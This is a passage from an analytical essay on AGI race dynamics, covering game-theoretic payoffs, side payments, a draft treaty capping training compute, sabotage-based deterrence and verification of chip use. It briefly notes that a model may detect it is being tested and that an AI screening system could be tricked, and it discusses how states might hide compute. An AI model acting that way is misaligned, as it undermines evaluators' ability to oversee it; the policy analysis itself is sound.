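1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
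4. Rivals are racing already or soon will be.

In a well-known 2024 essay arguing for racing, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If a rival could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for a year, it would have a strong motive to promise restraint and then cheat, which is a good reason to distrust its promises. Many supporters of racing accept that AGI could be dangerous, but argue that slowing down wouldn't help much because alignment researchers need advanced models, both to study and to do some of the research.

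Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that fit the case for racing. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. They then reduce mutual racing to 1, because they think it is more dangerous than supporters of racing allow. Alignment alone would do little to prevent a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, or the misuse of an AGI that does what its owner wants. AI could also help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would make nuclear deterrence less stable. A race also leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt, and for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them.

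They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and such a lead would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the leading model's weights, copy its abilities by training on its outputs, or sabotage the data centre. Very rapid progress might produce a big enough lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own system.

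The final payoffs don't quite support the conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Racing is never worse, so even slight doubt that the rival will hold back favours it. The argument would be stronger if racing while the rival holds back were worth less than 3, because racing risks a catastrophe that could be much worse than a rival's victory. A footnote mentions that possibility, but the payoffs don't include it.

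They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. In July 2025 they thought no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models had open weights. In a May 2026 draft, Tan treats the race as under way, and cites the fact that OpenAI closed its team for aligning superintelligent systems in 2024. His evidence shows that companies are in a hurry, but not that their governments would refuse to stop together.

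Their doubts about a decisive advantage seem to me the best part of the reply, because they weaken the case for racing even if the rival can't be trusted. A country that loses little by being slightly behind can risk trying restraint to see whether its rival does the same. But if a short lead is decisive, misjudging a rival once could be fatal, and distrust is much more reasonable.

### Conditional commitments

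A country that promises to hold back unconditionally gives its rival no new reason to do the same. In the low-risk example, the rival gets 80 by racing but only 60 by holding back. A conditional commitment, "we will hold back as long as you do", is better because it protects the country that makes it and because a rival that races will soon face a competitor.

This may be enough in an assurance game, where each side already prefers mutual restraint and needs only to believe that the other will keep its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side still gains by cheating until the other responds, so the speed of the response matters. Suppose that in the low-risk example a cheater expects a payoff of 35 if its rival responds at once and 80 if the rival never responds, with the payoff rising linearly with the delay. Cheating then beats the 60 from mutual restraint only if the rival takes more than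 about 56% of the race to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh find that at high risk, two companies can keep pacing without threatening to race. At low and intermediate risk, they can keep pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other speeds up, provided that both prefer pacing together to racing together. The threat is credible because, at those levels of risk, a company's best response to a racing rival is to race too.

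Secrecy makes the threat less effective. Suppose companies can hide a new model for six months, and the safe pace is half of top speed. A company that races during that time gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react, and it may keep that lead. At intermediate risk, pacing is stable only if the delay before rivals detect racing is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten it.

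Armstrong and colleagues found what looks like the opposite because teams in their model choose their precautions only once. A team that learns a rival is close can use that information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond when a rival speeds up, so openness makes cheating less profitable. Tan thinks both effects could occur in the same race. Reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to race early on, when each side could see that the other was years away, but a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. A commitment to hold back is therefore least reliable near the end, unless losing has become less frightening.

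### Side payments

Sharing the prize can make losing less frightening. In the low-risk example, suppose a lone racer who succeeds must give 30 of its 100 to the developer who held back. The racer now expects 0.8 × 70 = 56, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. The developer who held back expects 0.8 × 50 = 40, more than the 35 it would get by racing too. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, even though neither developer trusts the other more or worries more about catastrophe.

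Tan recommends something similar, a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to share its gains. In his model, sharing half would completely remove the incentive to be first. With the numbers used earlier, the winner would need to share about 48% to align the players' decisions with their joint interest. But the sharing happens after the race is won. If AGI gives the winner a decisive advantage, nobody will be able to make it share, and the other side will know that in advance. Sharing works best when the advantage is limited, which is also when countries have less reason to race.

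Countries could avoid this problem by providing benefits throughout the period of restraint, such as money, chips or access to existing models, and stopping if the other side cheats. This is most useful when only one side is tempted to race. Suppose one developer would hold back anyway, but its rival would gain an extra 20 by racing. The first developer could give the rival 25 to hold back and keep 35, which is more than the 16 it would get if the rival raced. If both are tempted, transfers between them can't solve the problem, because each would need more than 80 to hold back and mutual restraint gives them only 120 in total. They would need money from outside or a penalty for racing.

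Tan suggests requiring developers to put down a deposit, which they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To remove the incentive to deploy too early, the deposit would have to be twice the loss one player would suffer in a catastrophe, and he admits that nobody could pay that much. A smaller deposit would still make racing less attractive. A government could require deposits from companies under its own laws, but two rival powers would first have to agree on someone they both trusted to hold the money.

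## An agreement not to build: contents and enforcement

To agree not to build agent AGI, governments would have to specify what each must stop doing and what happens if one of them continues. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that does this in fifteen articles. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

### What the draft forbids

The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a finished system against that definition, so the rules apply to training. Any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

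| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the agreement, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale. In the monitored band, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

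The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip for data centres) to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. The draft can leave owners of smaller clusters alone because they could break the main ban only very slowly.

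The limit on further training is easier to break. Someone who started from a capable open-weight model could run the same sixteen chips in a basement and pass the 10²³ FLOP limit after about 73 days.

Because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, a limit on compute alone would allow steadily more capable models. The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international technical body would decide which projects to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish the forbidden work.

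### Why it limits compute instead of agents

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is easier to estimate in advance, and limiting it avoids having to distinguish tools from agents.

The draft does little about agents that already exist. Its rules on methods don't cover prompting or anything else that leaves a model's weights unchanged. A company could keep selling its current agents, and anyone with an open-weight model could still run it in a loop to pursue a goal, such as getting a refund from an airline. The draft is meant to stop more capable models from appearing, whether people use them as tools or as agents.

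This is reasonable only if existing models are safe enough to leave running. Scher and colleagues thought that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much. If they could, governments would have to police how people use finished models as well as how companies train new ones, which would be more invasive and much harder to check. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026, which suggests that models may already have this ability or be close to it. A treaty signed now would probably need stricter rules on use than the draft contains.

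The limits would also restrict a lot of harmless work. A company that wanted to train a large general model for translation would need an exemption, which either the United States or China could veto. The technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Research into making AI chips would stop, even though some of the same processes produce smartphone chips. Every supercomputer would count as a large cluster, so a weather service might have to admit foreign inspectors. A student who happened to discover a much more efficient way to train models would have to report it to the government and keep it secret. Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a halt would fail without such restrictions.

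### Membership, stages and the end of the halt

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other members. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its status is disputed. It could declare itself bound by the treaty without joining, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

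Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. In the path they sketch, the two powers first make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and warn each other of large training runs. The treaty takes effect only after they have next negotiated limits and tested inspections. The alert channel the two governments recently agreed on resembles one of the early steps, but it doesn't require anyone to train less.

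The treaty has no expiry date. The conditions for lifting the halt might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, protection against misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Because the council decides by consensus, either power could prolong the halt after the other thought it had served its purpose. The power that wanted to end the halt would then have to persuade the other or withdraw from the treaty.

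### A milder design

In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a slower route to superintelligence instead of an indefinite halt. Its "Plan A" is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough to prepare.

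*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an agreement in which countries declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop all new training, while existing models keep running. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. A company would have to share any discovery with its rivals, so it would gain less by hurrying.

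The following month, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed measures the United States could take alone. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies devote all their compute to serving customers. A less drastic rule would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish what they did with the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used it to improve its models would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

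Another option is to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI starts to speed up its own development, this rule slows that feedback loop more as the models improve. If it never does, the rule barely slows companies down, so people who doubt the feedback loop will happen have less reason to oppose it.

The AI Futures Project thinks the best option in principle, though hard to carry out well, is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Even under that limit, if three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be only about 58% (0.99⁵⁴). In the group's own example, the rule cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Outside assessors would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never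 happened, while companies pressed them for lower estimates.

These proposals differ mainly in what they leave legal:

| Measure | What it forbids | What it leaves legal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Building a certain kind of system | Everything else, including older systems |
| Pause | All frontier training, for a time | Running and selling existing models |
| Cap | Anything above a fixed ceiling | Any work below the ceiling, at any speed |
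| Slower pace | Advancing faster than a set rate | Building any system eventually |

The MIRI draft bans superintelligence, enforces the ban with a cap on compute, and aims to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Plan A begins with a pause, then lets development continue at a slower pace. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview about Plan A, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. That suggests AI systems able to do most jobs would arrive years before superintelligence. Plan A would therefore postpone agent AGI at most, and people would have to keep it safe by other means once it arrived.

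### How many parties are enough

One country acting alone can gain some time. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. That catch-up time is about twice Scher and colleagues' estimate. Slowing down might even preserve the lead if companies used the time to improve their security, because a foreign government could probably steal their models today. But an international agreement might provide years or decades.

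The United States and China could control most of the hardware needed for frontier AI if the countries that make advanced chips helped them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can make most of the AI chips now in use. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and much of it comes from South Korea. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all refused to supply a country, that country would find it very hard to build a frontier data centre from new parts.

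There are gaps, however, because China is developing its own chip supply chain, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. China would have to declare these chips if it joined the agreement, but if it stayed out, it would have enough of them to train models far above the limit.

Finished models are much harder to contain than chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. An open-weight model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so such a model would fit on a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

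The draft doesn't require its members to recall published models, so whenever an agreement begins, people outside its control will keep roughly the abilities that the leading companies had four months earlier. Delaying the agreement by two years would add about two years of progress to those abilities. Chip making is so concentrated that a handful of governments could plausibly stop the next generation of models, but they have good reason to start before the current generation is dangerous, because open weights spread.

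### From sanctions to sabotage

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects a violation first asks for an explanation. The other side has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The council can then send inspectors, demand closer monitoring, require a country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But each of these decisions needs consensus, and the council at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The procedure might work well against a small country that both powers want to stop, but it gives them little protection against each other.

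The draft relies on "protective actions" to stop forbidden projects. Any member with credible evidence of such a project may try to stop it, if necessary by cyberattack, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Outside emergencies, the member must first try other means, such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against measured actions, and the council reviews each one.

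Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, and to the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They add that such precedents show what governments can do, not that it will work. The comparison is also weak because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while an American attack on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would be an attack on a nuclear power. Even if that country had promised not to retaliate, it would find the promise hard to keep once attacked.

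### Deterrence without a treaty

Perhaps the two powers would restrain each other even if they signed nothing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A state that got superintelligence first could dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
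2. Its rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish.
3. They could see the project coming in time.
4. They could disable it without starting a major war.
5. Each state, expecting this, will hold back.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories. The threat alone might make countries police themselves. This situation may also arise by default if nobody negotiates anything better, though how stable it would be is very uncertain.

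Even a modest chance of successful sabotage can make racing unattractive. In the earlier low-risk example, a developer that raced alone expected 80, and mutual restraint gave each side 60. Suppose a racer whose project is sabotaged gets 20, and sabotage succeeds with probability q. Racing alone is then worth 80 − 60q, which is less than 60 once q passes one third. But to succeed, the rival must notice the project, dare to attack it and manage to disable it. If each of these is 70% likely given the ones before, q is 0.7³, or 34%, just above the threshold. If each is 60% likely, q is 22%, and racing alone is again the better choice. A larger prize also makes deterrence harder. If racing alone were worth 160 without sabotage, q would have to pass about 71%.

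Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective. Everybody can recognise a nuclear strike, but AI research advances gradually, and no single model marks the point where a rival has gone too far. Countries also can't easily see each other's progress or tell who carried out an act of sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

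*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang underestimate how hard it would be to observe a rival's hidden work. A government might miss a dangerous project, or bomb a harmless one because it feared missing a dangerous one.

Escalation becomes more likely as projects improve their defences, because the remaining ways to attack them are closer to open war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if well-funded projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles.

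Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend agreeing in advance on how responses would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in reply to critics that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. On this view, governments will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so it is better to turn that temptation into stable deterrence. This is a good reason to take the recommendations seriously, but it doesn't show that deterrence would hold without them.

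The recommendations also look much like parts of a treaty. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would give deterrence the clear red line it lacks, and the threat of sabotage would help enforce the limit. But a limit low enough to be safe would make the threat hard to believe, because few governments would risk a war over one training run that was slightly over the limit and probably harmless.

### Withdrawal, lost benefits and the enforcers' power

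Like most treaties, the MIRI draft lets members leave, with twelve months' notice. A country that leaves must first hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and others may still attack it if it then starts a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers can be weak. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A superpower that had decided to race would have even less reason to give up its chips before leaving.

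The danger is greater if computing power has piled up during the halt. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if a deal collapsed when the world had far more chips, AI could improve itself much faster than it would have without the deal. For someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely without a deal, this adds little risk. But if the risk without a deal is 10%, and a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, a failed agreement could be much worse than none. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the council limit chip production. Closing the factories and destroying existing chips would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but it would also end the safe uses that the draft tries to preserve.

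Plan A would enforce an agreement through "mutually assured compute destruction". In Forethought's description, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips work only while China keeps sending them encrypted messages telling them to continue. China could presumably stop sending these messages if it caught the United States cheating. China's data centres would be in Canada, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia would have interests of their own, and that such exposed assets could tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy the other side's during a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Plan A explains in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's compute, but barely explains how they would decide what to allow. A government might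 accept this much exposure to a partner it already trusted, but such a partner would be less likely to cheat.

A halt would also deny people the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, but reply that existing models would remain available and that research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. This is a fairly strong reply for a pause of a few years, because businesses and hospitals are still adopting the models they have. It is weaker for a halt of several decades. If a more capable general model would have found a cure for some cancer in 2032, many people would die waiting for it, and whether that is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Plan A would give up much less, since it lets models keep improving through the 2030s, but it would also accept more of the risk that the MIRI draft is meant to avoid.

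The last objection is that the agreement would give its enforcers too much power. Two governments would decide who could own a large cluster, which models anyone could train and which ideas scientists could publish. Scher and colleagues grant that a government could abuse these powers, and propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several states as safeguards. They answer that without an agreement, one to ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence, with little public oversight.

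How serious the objection is depends on what the authorities monitor. Some critics compared Plan A's chip tracking to an Orwellian dystopia, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison. It does seem exaggerated, since hardly anybody owns half a million dollars' worth of chips. The research limits in the MIRI draft are more intrusive, because officials would interview scientists, track their employment and punish some of them for what they taught. Rules that require judgement are also easier to abuse than simple numerical rules. The AI Futures Project makes this point against its own preferred limit on risk, since a government could pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked. A rule that every company must reserve 70% of its compute for customers would be much harder to abuse.

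## Seeing violations in time

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, which limits both training and research, inspectors must find the AI chips, show that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run, and detect forbidden research. A party that wants to cheat will do so where inspection is weakest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper.

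### From a limit to a number of chips

Suppose a chip delivers an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. One chip would need about 29,000 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so 1,000 chips would need 29 days and sixteen would need about five years. (The earlier figure of two years for sixteen H100s assumed faster but less precise arithmetic.)

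*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how easily outsiders could detect facilities of different sizes. The table combines the paper's descriptions with the times from this calculation and assumes about one kilowatt per chip.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | A very large site with its own cooling plant |
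| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | Nothing distinctive |

A project that could break the limit within days is hard to hide, and easily hidden projects need months or years. Verification relies on this difference in time, which shrinks as algorithms improve.

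### Finding the chips

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A building of 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 chips, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites work reliably down to about that size, based on a single analysis in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records can also reveal a data centre, because its load hardly changes between day and night, but inspectors need the power company's help to get the records. A site with 100 chips would not stand out by how much electricity it uses, because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much.

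All this assumes that nobody is hiding facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government does, outsiders cannot completely rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser found that a state could power and cool 100,000 chips on the seabed, and that the heat would rarely show at the surface.

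Maintenance would be much harder on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, something interrupted the run about every three hours, and nobody can repair a sealed capsule underwater. Construction would also be easy to notice. Perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships carry tracking transponders. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely.

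Another weakness of searching for buildings is that developers are learning to spread one training run across distant sites. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a government that divides 100,000 chips among twenty sites. Each site would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, a government could afford it. They therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of relying on finding the buildings.

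Fewer than twenty factories make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could register each new chip there, track it to a declared data centre, count the chips on later visits and install cameras to show that nobody removes any. They could start within a year if governments let them in.

A system for locating chips remotely would take two to four years to develop. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time its reply. A reply within a millisecond would mean the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

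Tracking new chips doesn't locate the ones that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even with more tracing, roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors have to search for them only once, when the agreement begins.

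### Checking known chips

The same chip can train a model or run a finished one, and both tasks consist of simple arithmetic. Inspectors therefore need evidence of what each chip is doing. The table lists Scher and Thiergart's main options, with their 2024 estimates of how long each would take to prepare.

| Method | What inspectors observe | Main weakness | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | The site's power use | All useful work stops | Under a year |
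| Slowing connections between groups of chips | Network equipment | New training methods may need less communication | Under a year |
| Comparing power use with that of approved work | Power and network activity | Inspectors must first see the code | Under two years |
| Re-running part of the declared work | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Both sides must trust the data centre that repeats it | One to five years |
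| Attaching a secure processor to each chip | The chip's operations or memory | Tampering and hidden flaws | Two to five years |

Limiting the speed of connections between chips may be the most useful method in the near future. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. When a finished model answers questions, small groups of chips can work separately and send out only text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips and only slow ones outside it, without reading any code. The slow connections might prevent finished models from handling images or video. A group of 128 chips is also too large for the MIRI limit, since it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months.

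In re-running, the owner of a data centre records the code, the data and intermediate copies of the model, and inspectors repeat short segments to see whether the results match. A match is good evidence that the declared run took place, but the owner may also have done other work. Inspectors must therefore add up the declared work and show that it leaves too little chip time for a violation. Researchers call this compute accounting.

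A low limit requires very precise accounting. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a forbidden run takes 29,000 of them, or 0.08%. To rule one out from the accounts alone, inspectors would have to explain more than 99.9% of the chips' time. Legitimate work can rarely be accounted for that precisely. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP actually uses 1.5 × 10²⁵, because the chips repeat some calculations to save memory. An owner who falsely claimed the same overhead could hide five runs at the MIRI limit.

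Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about catching larger violations. They describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, together they would catch it 88% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a project with a small, loyal staff might evade whistleblowers, interviews and spies all at once.

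Baker and colleagues' analysis covers only violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for three months perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the MIRI limit. They also expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, traffic readers and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on them.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, training a model of a given ability will take 1/27 as much compute after three years. Sixteen chips, which now need five years to train a model at the 10²⁴ limit, could then train an equally capable one in about 67 days.

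Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that estimates a factor of two to six a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about six, with a range from one to fifty, and a second method in the same paper gives about nine, with a range from three to forty. After three years of progress, the sixteen chips would need 226 days if the yearly factor is two, about eight days if it is six, and two and a half days if it is nine. If the factor is one, the lowest of these estimates, algorithms don't improve and the project still takes five years.

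A small project may gain less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. Together, the improvements it tested made training about eight times as efficient in tiny models trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. An earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000 times over ten years. Sixteen chips running for two months would perform far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP, so their gain would probably fall between the two.

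Even so, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to keep blocking the same systems. A little over a year later it would reach 10²² FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft leaves training unrestricted, and inspectors would have to detect projects with a hundredth of the original number of chips. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to maintain such a limit indefinitely. They would use verification mainly to watch the most advanced systems, so that people can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. The alternative is to restrict research so that algorithms improve more slowly.

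### Detecting forbidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce restrictions like those in the MIRI draft. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best ways to find secret projects, and governments could start using both immediately. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so investigators would know roughly whom to watch. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money, and asylum for their families. America's financial regulator already pays its whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search their files, but a small group that kept few records and trusted its members might still go unnoticed.

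Known AI companies would be easier to check. An AI system could screen all their code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations to inspectors. Inspectors would need to be sure that the companies submit everything and that nobody has tricked the system. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that permitted work doesn't explain. An unexplained improvement would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove a violation, because a model's abilities are hard to predict. A model may also detect that it is being tested.

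Inspectors with access to known data centres could also detect some secret research. Suppose a hidden team uses a few chips to discover a better training method, then rents a large data centre to apply it. If inspectors review the code of every large training run, they may notice the undeclared method. They would miss a team that had enough hidden chips to train its models too.

The early stages of research need little hardware. Scher cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100s' worth of computing power, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s would perform that many operations in under four days at the rate assumed earlier. The MIRI draft doesn't monitor clusters that small, and Scher calls them "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret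 team would probably need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

Even imperfect enforcement could slow progress a lot. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, 10% of the effort would improve efficiency by about 12% a year instead of tripling it. After three years at that rate, sixteen chips would still need about three and a half years to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model, compared with 67 days if efficiency had tripled each year.

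That calculation is crude, because the few researchers who carried on might be among the best, and AI systems could replace those who stopped. Investigators can interview researchers or persuade them to inform, but far fewer people would know about a project that ran copies of a model on hidden chips. Scher warns that once AI can do the research alone, a secret project needs only chips. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, so governments may not have long to introduce restrictions that rely on human witnesses.

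### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors could settle many of these questions today by reading a developer's code, but the code and weights are what a rival most wants to steal. An inspector who leaked them could give his government a frontier model and spread the abilities the agreement is meant to contain. Governments may also worry that a list of their data centres would help an enemy choose targets.

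A technique called Confidential Computing can reduce the exposure. Each side encrypts its information, and the chip gives access only to a program that both sides have approved. The program can return an answer as short as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. Existing chips may not be secure enough to protect such secrets from a major government, which might have planted a flaw during manufacture. Chinese and American officials could each reasonably suspect chips designed in the other's country.

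Scher and Thiergart expect that building a data centre both sides trust could take years. Until then, they say, physical access can often substitute for technology. For example, inspectors could live at a data centre and have little contact with home while they examine its code. They also advise governments to build AI data centres away from military bases, because foreign inspectors at a shared site would learn more than they need to.

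The conflict is milder under a complete halt than under rules that let some training continue. Inspectors can confirm that machines are off, or that their connections are slow, without learning what is in a model. If companies can still train models with approved methods, inspectors have to learn which methods they use. After its initial pause, Plan A would avoid some of this problem by making companies publish their algorithms, so they would have less to hide.

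### How much warning an agreement needs

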